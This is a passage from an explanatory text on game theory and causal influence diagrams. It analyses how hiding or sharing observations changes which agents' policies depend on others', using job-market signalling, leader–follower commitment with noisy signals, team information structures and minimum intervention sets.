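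Workers can also lose from the cut. Once the firm can't see degrees, it rejects everyone if fewer than 1/3 of applicants are hard-working. Suppose 1/4 are hard-working and the costs of university are the original ones. If the firm sees degrees, there is an equilibrium in which all of the hard-working and two-thirds of the lazy go to university, and the firm hires 2/5 of graduates and nobody else. The expected payoff is 1 for hard-working workers and 0 for lazy ones. After the cut, the hard-working lose their only way to distinguish themselves from the lazy, and nobody gets a job.

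The relevance graph of the cut game still has an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's, because the path from the firm's rule through Hire to the worker's payoff remains open. With these payoffs the worker can disregard the firm's rule, but in some other games with the same graph the worker can't. For example, if a degree raised the salary of anyone the firm hired, a worker would want to know the chance of being hired before paying for one. But the cut removes the cycle, so one can always solve the firm's decision first and the worker's second.

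### Ending a dependence through consequences

A forward path from A's action to B's payoff contains no information edge that a designer could cut unless the path passes through another decision.

Consider a paper mill that chooses whether to dump waste. A regulator sees whether it does and chooses whether to impose strict rules on all mills. A rival mill, which doesn't see the dumping, has to decide whether to buy a filter before the regulator announces its decision. The filter costs 2, and a mill without one loses 5 if strict rules come in. The path from the first mill to its rival is:

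First mill's rule → Dumping → Strict rules → Rival's payoff

The rival should buy the filter if the probability of strict rules is above 2/5. If the regulator imposes strict rules exactly when it sees dumping, that probability equals the probability that the first mill dumps, so the rival needs to know the first mill's decision rule.

Now suppose we cut the edge that lets the regulator see the dumping. This closes the path. For any given regulator's rule, strict rules are equally likely whether or not the first mill dumps, and the rival only has to compare that probability with 2/5. The first mill's rule is no longer relevant to the rival's, although neither of them has lost any information. The regulator may be worse off, because if it cares about dumping, it must now predict what it used to see. This creates a new dependence of the regulator's rule on the first mill's.

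The rival's best policy still depends on the regulator's. The path from the regulator's rule through Strict rules to the rival's payoff doesn't pass through any further decision, so it has no information edge to cut.

The same would be true of the first mill if its waste reached the rival directly. Suppose both mills draw water from one river, and the waste damages the rival's machines unless the rival has a filter. The graph then has an extra arrow from Dumping to the rival's payoff. The rival needs to know how likely the first mill is to dump, whatever the regulator sees. Showing the rival whether the first mill has dumped would help, but that adds information instead of removing it.

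A simultaneous game may have no information edges. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Neither sees the other's choice, but the graph still has an open path from each prisoner's rule to the other's payoff. With these prison terms, the dependence exists only in the graph, because Bob does better by confessing whatever Alice does. Confessing saves him one year if she stays silent and three years if she confesses. Mishra and colleagues point out that both prisoners would still confess if the term for a double confession were any length under five years.

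If Bob serves six years when both confess, his best choice depends on Alice's. He should still confess if she stays silent, but if she confesses he does better to stay silent and serve five years instead of six. A designer can't remove this dependence by withholding information, because the prisoners already observe nothing.

### Reasons for influencing another agent

These two kinds of dependence explain why B might need to know A's rule. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, started from the agent who acts, and asked when A has any reason to care which action it takes. They found four *reasoning patterns*, each of which corresponds to certain paths in the graph. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe them informally as follows:

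- **Direct effect:** A's action affects A's own payoff without going through another agent's decision. The cost of university to the worker is an example.
- **Manipulation:** A changes B's payoff so that B will act in a way that suits A. For example, an employer may raise the overtime rate so that staff choose to work late.
- **Signalling:** A knows something that matters to B and chooses an action that conveys it, expecting B to respond in a way that suits A. The worker does this by getting a degree.
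- **Revealing or denying:** A controls how much B finds out about something that matters to B. The worker who gets coaching makes the test less informative for the firm.

In every pattern except direct effect, B responds after A acts, and that response affects A's payoff. A therefore has to predict B's response to know the consequences of its own action. B can respond only if it sees A's action or an effect of it. If a designer hides from B everything that A's action affects, A cannot manipulate B, signal to B or control what B learns.

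In both signalling and revealing or denying, B depends on A through inference. The collider in signalling is A's action, while in revealing or denying it is a later variable that A's action affects, as in the coaching example. In manipulation, B may not depend on A at all. For example, staff who know the overtime rate can decide whether to work late without knowing how the employer chose it. Cutting information to protect B's independence would be pointless in that case, and the staff would have to guess their pay.

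Pfeffer and Gal prove that these four patterns cover every situation in which an agent cares about its decision, provided that agents play *well-distinguishing* strategies, in which they don't vary their actions with information that makes no difference to their payoffs. They also prove that if a graph contains one of the patterns, some probabilities and payoffs for that graph make the agent care. If none of the patterns is present at a decision, the agent has no reason to prefer any action there, so Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm replaces the decision with a random draw.

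In the job market game, the worker has two patterns, direct effect and signalling. Hiding degrees from the firm removes signalling and leaves only the direct effect, the cost of studying, so nobody goes to university after the cut.

Unlike s-reachability, the reasoning patterns also take into account whether the sender has any reason to let its action depend on the hidden fact. In a card game from *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008), one agent sees a card that is high, middle or low and tells a second agent what it is, truthfully or not. The second agent wins $30 for guessing the card correctly. The first gets $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is middle and $1 if it is low, whatever the card is.

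Under s-reachability, the sender's rule is relevant to the guesser's because the guesser sees a message that may depend on the card. For example, if the sender always told the truth, the guesser should believe every message. But the sender wants a guess of "high" whatever the card is, so it has no reason to vary its message with the card. Antos and Pfeffer conclude that the guesser will ignore the message. They say signalling requires the hidden fact to matter to both agents, and the card doesn't matter to the sender.

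Spence's condition that education must cost more for less productive people plays the same role in the job market. If university cost every worker the same, workers' temperament would not affect their own payoff. The firm's best response would still depend on the rule workers followed, but workers would have no reason to follow a rule that depended on temperament. A designer who could equalise the costs might therefore not need to hide any information.

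### Fixing an action or a rule instead

Mishra and colleagues consider other ways to make the firm's best policy independent of the worker's. One is to dictate the firm's rule, for example by forcing it to reject every applicant. The firm then has no choice of policy, so its policy can't depend on the worker's. In this example, the firm's expected payoff would be −0.5 and workers would get nothing.

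A rule forcing the firm to hire everyone would do less harm. The firm would get 0.5 and workers would get 5, the same as when the firm can't see degrees. But the designer would have to know in advance that hiring everyone is right. If the share of hard-working people fell to 1/4, a firm that couldn't see degrees would stop hiring and expect −0.25, while a firm forced to hire everyone would expect −0.75.

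Mishra and colleagues object that dictating a rule goes somewhat against the spirit of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules under which agents' own choices produce a desired result. Dictating a rule makes the firm independent of the worker only by taking away the decision that was supposed to be independent. If the degree is withheld instead, the firm can still choose but no longer has a reason to consider the worker's policy.

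The other option is to fix the worker's action, for example by sending everyone to university. Attendance then no longer depends on temperament or on the worker's rule, so this closes the path to the firm's payoff and also satisfies the stricter test. The firm still sees degrees, but everyone has one, so it learns nothing from them and hires everyone. University lowers a worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, leaving an expected payoff of 3.5.

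Mishra and colleagues apply their objection only to dictating the firm's rule, because the firm is the agent they want to make independent. Fixing the worker's action leaves the firm free to choose but takes away the worker's choice, so a designer who values both agents' freedom has much the same reason to avoid it.

As with the university lottery, the result changes if the firm doesn't know about the change. In the equilibrium where nobody went to university, the firm might have planned to reject graduates, and Hammond and colleagues calculate that workers forced to go could then expect a payoff as low as −1.5.

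A designer could also change the payoffs and leave the agents' choices alone, but this can create dependences. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a reward that frees both prisoners if both stay silent. If Bob is silent, Alice then does equally well by staying silent or confessing, but if he confesses, she still does better by confessing. Her set of best choices now depends on his choice. Suppose only Alice hears of the reward, and she picks at random between silence and confession while Bob confesses as before. Adding the reward then raises the expected total sentence from 4 years to 4.5.

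Changing the chance variables is even harder, because they usually represent facts a designer can't control. Mishra and colleagues imagine moving the job market to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working. Every worker there gets a job in every equilibrium, as they do when the firm can't see degrees. But the firm in EffortVille still sees degrees and may plan to reject applicants without one. In that equilibrium, everyone goes to university and gets a payoff of 4, even though nobody doubts that they are hard-working.

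## When does cutting information create a dependence, and when does sharing it remove one?

In the paper mill example, hiding the dumping from the regulator ends the rival mill's dependence on the first mill but makes the regulator depend on the first mill, because the regulator can no longer condition on the dumping when it chooses. Withholding an observation can close a path on which the observed variable is a collider, but it can also open a path on which that variable is the middle of a chain or fork.

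Cutting an observation can create a new dependence only for the decision that loses it. Every other decision keeps the same observations, and removing an arrow from the graph can't open a path for those decisions. Any new path must also run through the withheld variable to the agent's payoff. A cut therefore adds no dependence if the agent's other observations already provide all the information the withheld one carried about that payoff.

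Mishra and colleagues call a change to a game *incentive invariant* if it neither adds nor removes a dependence. Hiding a move that another agent used to see often adds or removes one. This can happen in a game with only two decisions.

### Hiding a leader's move

Mishra and colleagues take the game from Letchford and Conitzer (2010). A leader chooses the top or bottom row of a payoff table (T or B), and a follower then chooses the left or right column (L or R). Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

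| Leader | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B, whatever the follower does. It also gets 2 more when the follower plays R rather than L, regardless of its own move. The follower's best response is L to T and R to B.

Suppose first that the follower sees the leader's move. The only path that could make the leader's rule relevant to the follower's is:

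Leader's rule → Leader's move → Follower's payoff

The follower has observed the leader's move, which is the middle of a chain, so the path is closed. The follower compares its two payoffs in the row the leader chose. The leader can work out that the follower will answer T with L, which gives the leader 2, and B with R, which gives the leader 3. The leader plays B, and the payoffs are 3 for the leader and 2 for the follower.

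Removing the information edge from the leader's move to the follower's decision opens the path, because nothing on it is observed any more. If the leader plays T with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from L and 2(1 − *p*) from R, so it should play L only if *p* is above 2/3. The follower therefore has to know the leader's policy to tell which move is better.

The leader's incentives change too. The leader used to play B because the follower would see this and respond with R. If the follower can't respond, B gives the leader 1 less than T, so the leader plays T. The follower expects this and plays L. The payoffs are now 2 and 1, each 1 lower than before the cut.

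A promise to play B wouldn't help the leader, because the follower knows the leader would gain by breaking it. The leader would need a way to commit visibly to a policy.

Before the cut, the relevance graph had a single arrow, from the follower's rule to the leader's. The cut adds one in the other direction. With these payoffs, though, the leader can ignore the follower's rule because T is always better.

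Under best-response reachability, the follower's rule depended on the leader's even before the cut. As in the taxi game, there is a second Nash equilibrium, in which the follower makes a non-credible threat to play L whatever it sees, and the leader therefore plays T.

### Blurring the move instead

Suppose the follower sees the leader's move imperfectly, through a signal, "T" or "B", that is wrong one time in ten. The graph gains a chance variable for the signal, with an arrow from the leader's move and an information edge to the follower's decision. The follower observes the signal but not the move itself, so the path from the leader's rule through the move to the follower's payoff is open, just as it is when the follower sees nothing.

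The graph is the same whether the signal is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. Any noise at all therefore opens the path. Because the path has no collider, this is a dependence through consequences, even though the follower uses Bayes' rule to interpret the signal. It has to weigh how often the leader plays T against how often the signal is wrong. With a 10% error rate, the follower's best policy is:

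- to play R whatever the signal, if the leader plays T less than 2/11 of the time;
- to play L after "T" and R after "B", if the leader plays T between 2/11 and 18/19 of the time;
- to play L whatever the signal, if the leader plays T more than 18/19 of the time.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. In the game above, if the leader always plays B and the follower knows it, the follower treats every "T" signal as an error and plays R regardless. But then the leader gets 4 from T and only 3 from B, so always playing B can't be part of an equilibrium.

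If the leader always plays T, the follower ignores the signal and plays L, and the leader has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where no one randomises, and its payoffs of 2 and 1 are the same as when the leader's move is hidden. A smaller error rate doesn't help, because a follower that is already certain of the leader's move has no use for even a very accurate signal.

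Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which agents randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome that would occur if the move were fully visible.

We can find the corresponding equilibrium of the game above by working out when each agent is willing to randomise. Playing B lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and a response of R raises it by 2, so the leader is indifferent between T and B if playing B raises the chance of R by 1/2. Suppose the follower always plays R after "B" and plays L with probability *x* after "T". The follower sees "T" 90% of the time if the leader plays T and 10% of the time if it plays B. Switching from T to B therefore raises the chance of R by 0.8*x*, and setting this equal to 1/2 gives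 *x* = 0.625.

The follower, for its part, is indifferent after "T" only if the leader has then played T with probability 2/3:

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) = 2/3

This gives *p* = 2/11. After a "B" signal, the leader has almost certainly played B, so the follower should play R. Playing B earns the leader 3 unless a false "T" signal leads the follower to play L, so the leader's expected payoff is 3 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.625 = 2.875.

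A third equilibrium, also mixed, is close to the outcome with a hidden move. The table compares all three equilibria with the outcomes when the follower sees the move perfectly or not at all.

| What the follower sees | Chance that the leader plays T | Chance of L after "T" | Chance of L after "B" | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move (subgame perfect) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
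| Signal with 10% error | 2/11 | 0.625 | 0 | 2.875 | 1.64 |
| Signal with 10% error | 18/19 | 1 | 0.375 | 2.125 | 0.95 |
| Signal with 10% error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | L always | L always | 2 | 1 |

As the error rate shrinks, the payoffs in the second row approach those in the first. At 1%, the leader plays T about 2% of the time and earns 2.99. But if the signal is wrong more than a quarter of the time, playing B can't raise the chance of R by as much as 1/2, so the leader always plays T and the mixed equilibria disappear.

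### Which equilibrium to expect

With a 10% error rate, the leader thus gets 0.125, 0.875 or 1 less than when its move is visible, depending on the equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to the visible-move outcome. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) examined many processes by which players might learn or evolve, and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

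In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game of this kind for money. The leader faced the same trade-off as above, with the amounts multiplied by 1.60 and paid in marks. The counterpart of B earned the leader 1.60 marks less than the other action whatever the follower did, but a favourable response from the follower was worth 3.20 marks. Each student kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many leaders chose the counterpart of B.

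| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Leaders | Chose it in the first round | Chose it in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

With a 10% error rate, most leaders at first played as Bagwell's result predicts, but they moved away from that play with experience. Followers did not behave as predicted even at the start. In the pure equilibrium, they should ignore a signal that the leader has played the counterpart of B, but they did so in only 16 of 212 cases.

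Huck and Müller explain that followers mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual move and played the best response to it, and leaders learned to count on this. In the game with T and B, if the follower believed every signal, B would be worth 2.8 to the leader and T only 2.2, so the leader would play B. The follower would then get 1.8, more than in any equilibrium with a 10% error rate. It could get 2 by ignoring the signal and always playing R, but leaders who came to expect that would switch to T.

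A follower may also have good reason to respond to the signal if the leader sometimes makes the wrong move by accident. Suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and a leader that means to play B accidentally plays T more than about 2% of the time. A "T" signal is then more than twice as likely to come from a slip as from a false reading, so the follower should play L. This makes B the leader's best plan again. In this game, Bagwell's argument against B holds only if such slips are less than about twice as common as false signals.

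The experiment gave each player only two actions. Huck and Müller think that with more actions, play might settle somewhere between the outcome when the leader's move is visible and the outcome when it is hidden, though they doubt that the leader would lose its whole advantage. The theory is also less reassuring with more players. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with several leaders and several followers. They found that a pure subgame perfect equilibrium may not survive even tiny amounts of noise. At least one subgame perfect outcome still has equilibria near it when the noise is small, but this can fail for special combinations of payoffs, such as exact ties.

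Charging the follower for a perfect observation can have the same effect as noise. A follower that is certain of the leader's move won't pay to see it, and a leader that nobody watches has no reason to play B. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, including some models of firms competing over quantities or prices, a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as when the follower can't see the leader's move at all. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often.

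In the game with T and B, an equilibrium with randomisation remains when looking lowers the follower's payoff, as it does when there is noise. If looking lowers that payoff by 0.1, the leader can play T one time in ten, while the follower looks half the time and plays R without looking the other half. The leader then gets 3, the same as if the follower always looked, and the follower gets 1.8.

An agent can benefit from losing an observation, even when the loss makes its best policy depend on another agent's. In Huck and Müller's game, hiding the leader's move from the follower would create this dependence, but it would also raise the follower's earnings from 2.40 to 4.80 marks and lower the leader's from 4.80 to 3.20.

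### Showing the firm what the worker knows

Letting the follower see the leader's move removes a dependence through consequences. Sharing information can also remove a dependence through inference, if it gives an agent the fact they were trying to infer. In the job market game, the path from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff runs through University and Temperament. Hiding the degree closes the path at University, while showing the firm the worker's temperament closes it at Temperament, the middle of a fork. If the firm already knows that an applicant is lazy, it learns nothing more about them from a degree, whichever workers go to university. Under s-reachability, the worker's rule is therefore no longer relevant to the firm's, even if the firm still sees degrees.

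With Hammond and colleagues' payoffs, the firm now hires hard-working workers and rejects lazy ones. A degree can't change its decision, so nobody goes to university. If half the workers are hard-working, the firm's expected payoff is 1.5. Hard-working workers get 5 and lazy ones get 0, for an average of 2.5. If the firm saw neither temperament nor degrees, its expected payoff would be 0.5 and every worker would get 5. Compared with that case, sharing temperament raises the firm's payoff by 1, lowers each lazy worker's by 5, and leaves each hard-working worker's unchanged.

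The firm can see either, both or neither of the two facts about an applicant:

| What the firm sees | Worker's rule relevant under s-reachability? | Under best-response reachability? | Firm's payoff | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 0.5 | 5 |
| Degree only | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| Temperament only | No | No | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | No | Yes | 1.5 | 2.5 (subgame perfect) |

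Giving the firm more information can thus first create the dependence and then remove it. If a designer starts from the last row and hides temperament, perhaps to protect the worker's privacy, the firm gains a reason to interpret degrees. Hiding the degree as well would remove that reason.

The last two rows differ only under the stricter test. A firm that sees both facts can plan to reject hard-working applicants who have no degree. Rejecting such an applicant would be foolish, but the firm never has to do it, because the plan leads all hard-working people to go to university. Their payoff is then 4 instead of 5. To rule this out without relying on subgame perfection, the designer would have to share applicants' temperament with the firm and hide whether they have a degree.

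Whether workers prefer sharing to hiding depends on what fraction of them are hard-working. If only a quarter are, a firm that sees nothing hires no one. A firm that sees temperament still gives every hard-working applicant a job worth 5, and expects 0.75 instead of −0.25. Lazy workers get 0 either way, so sharing makes nobody worse off.

The arrow from Temperament to Hire means that the firm sees the worker's temperament directly. Having workers describe themselves isn't enough, because what a worker says is another action, and lazy workers would claim to be hard-working if it got them a job. The firm would have to know how workers choose what to say, so its best policy would again depend on theirs, with a statement in place of a degree.

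If a test of temperament is sometimes wrong, the firm still needs to know the worker's policy, just as it would with a blurred view of the leader's move. Suppose the test is right nine times in ten and the firm also sees degrees. An applicant with a degree fails the test. If only the hard-working go to university, the test result must be wrong and the firm should hire the applicant. If everybody goes, the applicant is hard-working with probability 1/10 and the firm should reject them.

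Hiding the degree solves this problem, because the test result doesn't depend on anything the worker does. The firm should hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, which earns it 1.2 on average, compared with 0.5 if it sees nothing. Workers again get 2.5 on average, with 4.5 for the hard-working and 0.5 for the lazy.

### When the agents share a payoff

Unlike a lazy worker, the members of a *team* have no reason to object to sharing information, because they all receive the same payoff and differ only in what they know and do. If a member gains an observation, the team can ignore it and act as before, so its best achievable payoff doesn't fall unless obtaining the observation itself reduces the payoff.

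A team may still have to signal. Suppose a machine is faulty half the time. One engineer can see whether it is faulty and can slow it down. A second engineer sees only the machine's speed and decides whether to repair it. Repairing a faulty machine adds 4 to the team's payoff, and repairing a sound one subtracts 4. Slowing the machine subtracts 1 and has no direct benefit.

The first engineer can slow the machine whenever it is faulty, to signal that it needs repair. The team's expected reward is then 1.5. It is the same under the opposite convention, where the first engineer slows the machine when it is sound. But if the two engineers follow different conventions, the expected reward falls to −2.5, so the second engineer has to know which convention the first one uses.

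Hiding the speed from the second engineer would remove this dependence, but the team's expected payoff would be 0, because repairing a machine without any information gains as much as it loses. Showing the second engineer the fault as well as the speed also removes the dependence, and it raises the team's payoff to 2, because the second engineer repairs exactly the faulty machines and the first no longer wastes money on slowing them.

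Ho and Chu (1972) gave a general condition for teams of this kind. An information structure, which specifies who knows what and when, is *partially nested* if any member whose observations can be affected by another's action also knows everything the other knew when acting. No member then has a reason to signal, because anyone who could receive the signal already has the information it would convey.

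The condition addresses dependence that arises through inference. If an action also affects the team's payoff in a way that changes what another member should do, that member may need to see the action itself, as the follower needed to see the leader's move.

Control theorists also call structures that satisfy the condition *quasi-classical*. In a *classical* structure, each member knows everything that earlier members knew, whether or not the earlier actions affect what that member observes. Structures that are neither classical nor quasi-classical are *non-classical*. The engineers' original problem is non-classical, because the first engineer affects the speed that the second sees, but only the first knows about the fault.

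Sharing only part of the information can turn a quasi-classical structure into a non-classical one. If the second engineer sees neither the fault nor the speed, the first can't affect what the second observes, so the structure is trivially quasi-classical. Showing the second engineer only the speed makes it non-classical, and showing the fault as well makes it quasi-classical again. The firm's knowledge of degrees and temperament followed the same pattern.

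Teams that can choose what to share therefore have to choose carefully. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies this choice for teams of learning programs. In each round of its model, every agent decides which private information to share with all the others, and then everyone acts. The team tries to maximise its total reward minus a penalty for communicating. A fixed arrangement may already give all agents some information in common, and this determines the information structure the team starts with.

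If the team starts from a non-classical structure, finding even a nearly optimal way to share and act is computationally intractable in general. Liu and colleagues therefore focus on teams that start from a quasi-classical structure, and give conditions under which any further sharing keeps the structure quasi-classical. When these conditions fail, the problem can become intractable.

Liu and colleagues' algorithms convert the team's problem into one where what agents infer from their common information doesn't depend on the strategies they have been following. The firm gains something similar by seeing temperament, because it can then judge an applicant without knowing the worker's policy. For several examples that meet the conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the time and data their algorithms need grow *quasi-polynomially* with the size of the problem, which is faster than any fixed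 power of the size but much slower than exponentially.

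## How do we find the smallest set of cuts?

The games so far have had so few information edges that we could find the right cut by trying them, but larger games need a method. Mishra and colleagues propose listing the open paths behind a dependence and looking for the fewest changes that break them all. This finds some good cuts, but it can't find those that hide something from the agent the designer wants to make independent.

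### Breaking every path

The method applies to anything an agent's best rule can depend on. A variable's *mechanism* is whatever its extra parent in the mechanised graph stands for: its decision rule, probabilities or payoffs. A *reachability path* is a path that makes some mechanism relevant to some decision rule. In the job market game, two reachability paths lead from the worker's rule to the firm's:

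- Worker's rule → University ← Temperament → Firm's payoff
- Worker's rule → University

The first satisfies the payoff condition and is the only one that counts under s-reachability. The second satisfies the observation condition because the firm sees University, and it counts only under best-response reachability.

Mishra and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers changes to the inputs of a single variable, X. If every reachability path from a mechanism to a decision rule contains an arrow into X, and the change removes that arrow, the mechanism is no longer relevant to the rule. Under s-reachability, for example, the only path contains the arrow from Temperament to University, so if workers don't know their own temperament, the firm's best policy no longer depends on theirs.

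The proposition works because this kind of change leaves the firm's own observations alone, so it can close paths but can't open any.

Adding an input can open a path, though. Suppose workers no longer know their temperament directly but see a school report that reflects it. This removes the old path but creates a new one from University back through the report to Temperament. The wording of Proposition 1 doesn't exclude such a change, although Mishra and colleagues add that a change creates a dependence if it creates a reachability path.

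### The minimum intervention set

Sometimes no single variable lies on every path, so the designer has to change several. For each reachability path, Mishra and colleagues list every game variable that an arrow on the path enters from another game variable. They then look for the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from every list, called a *minimum hitting set*. If the lists were {P, Q}, {Q, R} and {R, S}, no variable would be on all three, but Q and R together would form a minimum hitting set.

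Mishra and colleagues call the result the *minimum intervention set*. They treat its size as a measure of how robust a dependence is, since it is meant to be the number of variables one must change to remove the dependence for every choice of probabilities and payoffs.

In the job market game under s-reachability, the single path has arrows into University and the firm's payoff. Changing either variable breaks the path, so the dependence has a robustness of one. The change to University keeps workers ignorant of their temperament, while the change to the payoff makes the firm indifferent to it.

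This example shows a weakness in the measure. Utility variables have no effects, so every path that ends at one ends with an arrow into it. If the agent has only one utility variable, that variable is on every list under s-reachability, and the robustness is always one, however many paths there are. To tell fragile dependences from robust ones, we have to leave out variables that the designer can't change, which will often include the utility variables.

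The measure also counts variables rather than arrows. Hiding ten things from one agent at one decision counts as one change, because it changes the inputs of only one variable. A designer who wants to withhold as few observations as possible should count information edges instead.

*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) repeats Proposition 1 but defines the minimum intervention set as the variables that appear on *every* list. Changing any one of those variables would be enough. In the job market game, the set has two members although one change suffices. With the lists {P, Q}, {Q, R} and {R, S}, the set is empty even though the dependence remains. The hitting set fits the stated purpose better.

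### A job market with grades

We can test the method on a slightly larger game. Suppose the firm also sees workers' grades, which depend on both temperament and education. The graph gains a chance variable, Grades, with arrows from Temperament and University and an information edge to Hire. Grades don't affect anyone's payoff directly. The designer can make three cuts:

- **a:** workers don't know their own temperament;
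- **b:** the firm doesn't see whether a worker went to university;
- **c:** the firm doesn't see grades.

The table shows whether the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's after each combination of cuts.

| Cuts | What the firm sees | Open link between University and Temperament | Relevant under s-reachability? | Under best-response reachability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Education, grades | University ← Temperament | Yes | Yes |
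| a | Education, grades | None | No | Yes |
| b | Grades | University ← Temperament, and University → Grades ← Temperament | Yes | Yes |
| c | Education | University ← Temperament | Yes | Yes |
| a, b | Grades | University → Grades ← Temperament | Yes | Yes |
| a, c | Education | None | No | Yes |
| b, c | Nothing | None | No | No |
| a, b, c | Nothing | None | No | No |

The s-reachability column shows whether an open path runs from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff. Only Temperament and Hire have arrows into the payoff, and the test counts Hire as observed, so an open path can reach the payoff only through Temperament. The path starts with the arrow from the worker's rule into University, so each row depends on whether it can continue from University to Temperament.

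Without cut a, the arrow from Temperament makes University a collider. The path is open at University if the firm sees University or its effect, Grades. The firm sees at least one of them in the first row and after b or c alone. After b and c together, it sees neither, so the path is closed.

After cut a, the only possible link is University → Grades ← Temperament. If the firm sees education, the link is closed at University, which is now the middle of a chain. If the firm doesn't see grades, the link is closed at Grades, which is a collider. The link is open only if the firm sees grades but not education, as happens after cuts a and b.

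Under best-response reachability, the worker's rule stays relevant as long as the firm sees anything that the worker's choice affects. That choice affects both University and Grades, so the designer must hide both from the firm.

### Why a second cut can undo the first

A numerical example shows what goes wrong when the designer adds b to a. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and the payoffs are the usual ones. Hard-working people who go to university get high grades, and everyone else has low grades, including people who don't go.

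After cut a alone, the firm can choose its rule without knowing the worker's policy. Graduates with high grades are hard-working and those with low grades are lazy. Someone without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2, because workers who don't know their temperament can't base their choice on it. The firm should therefore hire everyone except graduates with low grades.

If the firm can't see education either, it can't tell a lazy graduate from someone who never went. When a share *g* of workers goes to university, an applicant with low grades is hard-working with probability (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*). This is above the firm's threshold of 1/3 only if *g* is below 1/2, so the firm needs to know the worker's policy again. The game with both cuts has three kinds of equilibrium:

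| Workers who go to university | Applicants with low grades whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 2/5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All | None | 1 | 1.5 |

With cut a alone, only one of these outcomes is subgame perfect. In that outcome, the firm hires people without a degree, so nobody goes to university and workers get 5.

After cut a alone, everybody going is also a Nash equilibrium, so a fails the stricter test. This equilibrium relies on the firm's non-credible threat to reject anyone without a degree, which raises the firm's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5. A designer who can't rule out such threats has to make cuts b and c, so the smallest successful set has two edges instead of one.

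Hammond and colleagues give a general way to adapt the test to other assumptions about how agents choose. The designer finds the smallest set of probabilities that determines the agent's choice, then checks whether the other agent's rule can change any of them. For s-reachability, these are the probabilities of the agent's payoffs given its action and observations. Best-response reachability adds the probabilities of the observations themselves. A designer who expects agents to settle for a good enough payoff would need to work out the corresponding set.

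### What the paths leave out

Under s-reachability, the uncut game with grades has only one reachability path, the same as in the original game. If payoffs are off limits, Mishra and colleagues' method therefore selects University, which leads to cut a. Cut a alone is the smallest successful set. However, adding a variable to a hitting set always gives another hitting set, while adding cut b to cut a brings the dependence back. A list of paths from the original graph does not show this, because cut b changes which variables the firm observes, and so which paths are open.

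The method could never have selected b or c. Any arrow into the firm's decision comes from something the firm observes. On a path containing that arrow, the observed variable would be the middle of a chain or fork, so the path would be closed. Arrows into the firm's decision are therefore never on a reachability path, and the minimum intervention set never involves hiding anything from the firm. Mishra and colleagues correctly point out that hiding degrees from the firm ends the dependence in the original game, but this doesn't follow from Proposition 1, because the cut closes a collider without removing any arrow on the path.

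Under best-response reachability, the path Worker's rule → University causes a further problem because it has no arrow between variables of the game. Its list is therefore empty, and no set of cuts can hit it. Mishra and colleagues get around this in their example by sending every worker to university, which overrides the worker's rule. If we count the arrow from the worker's rule as an arrow into University, the definition has a solution again. But that solution dictates the worker's choice, even though hiding education and grades would leave both agents free to choose.

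The hitting set can also be too large. In the game after cut b, the firm sees only grades. If the designer can't change the payoffs, the two open paths to the firm's payoff have the lists {University} and {Grades}, so the method selects two variables to change when changing one is enough. If grades came from an exam that university didn't help with, the firm would see nothing that the worker's choice affected, and both paths would close. The arrow from University to Grades isn't on the path University ← Temperament, but it keeps that path open by letting the firm observe an effect of the collider.

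A hitting set of changes ends the dependence if the changes only remove inputs and leave the target agent's own observations alone. But if another agent loses an observation, the changes may create a new dependence for that agent. In the leader–follower game, for example, hiding the leader's move made the follower's best policy depend on the leader's. The only safe check is to redraw the graph with the proposed cuts and rerun the test for every dependence the designer cares about.

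### Hiding something without changing any dependence

A designer may want to withhold information for another reason, such as privacy, without changing who depends on whom. This is called incentive invariance. Under Mishra and colleagues' definition, the paths themselves may change, but each mechanism and decision rule must have at least one reachability path between them afterwards exactly when they had at least one before.

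Hiding education from the firm isn't incentive invariant in the original job market, because it ends the firm's dependence on the worker. It is incentive invariant in the game with grades, where cut b doesn't change which mechanisms are relevant to each player's rule under best-response reachability. For the firm's rule, these are the worker's rule, the probabilities of temperament and grades, and the firm's payoffs. For the worker's rule, they are the firm's rule, the same probabilities, and the worker's payoffs.

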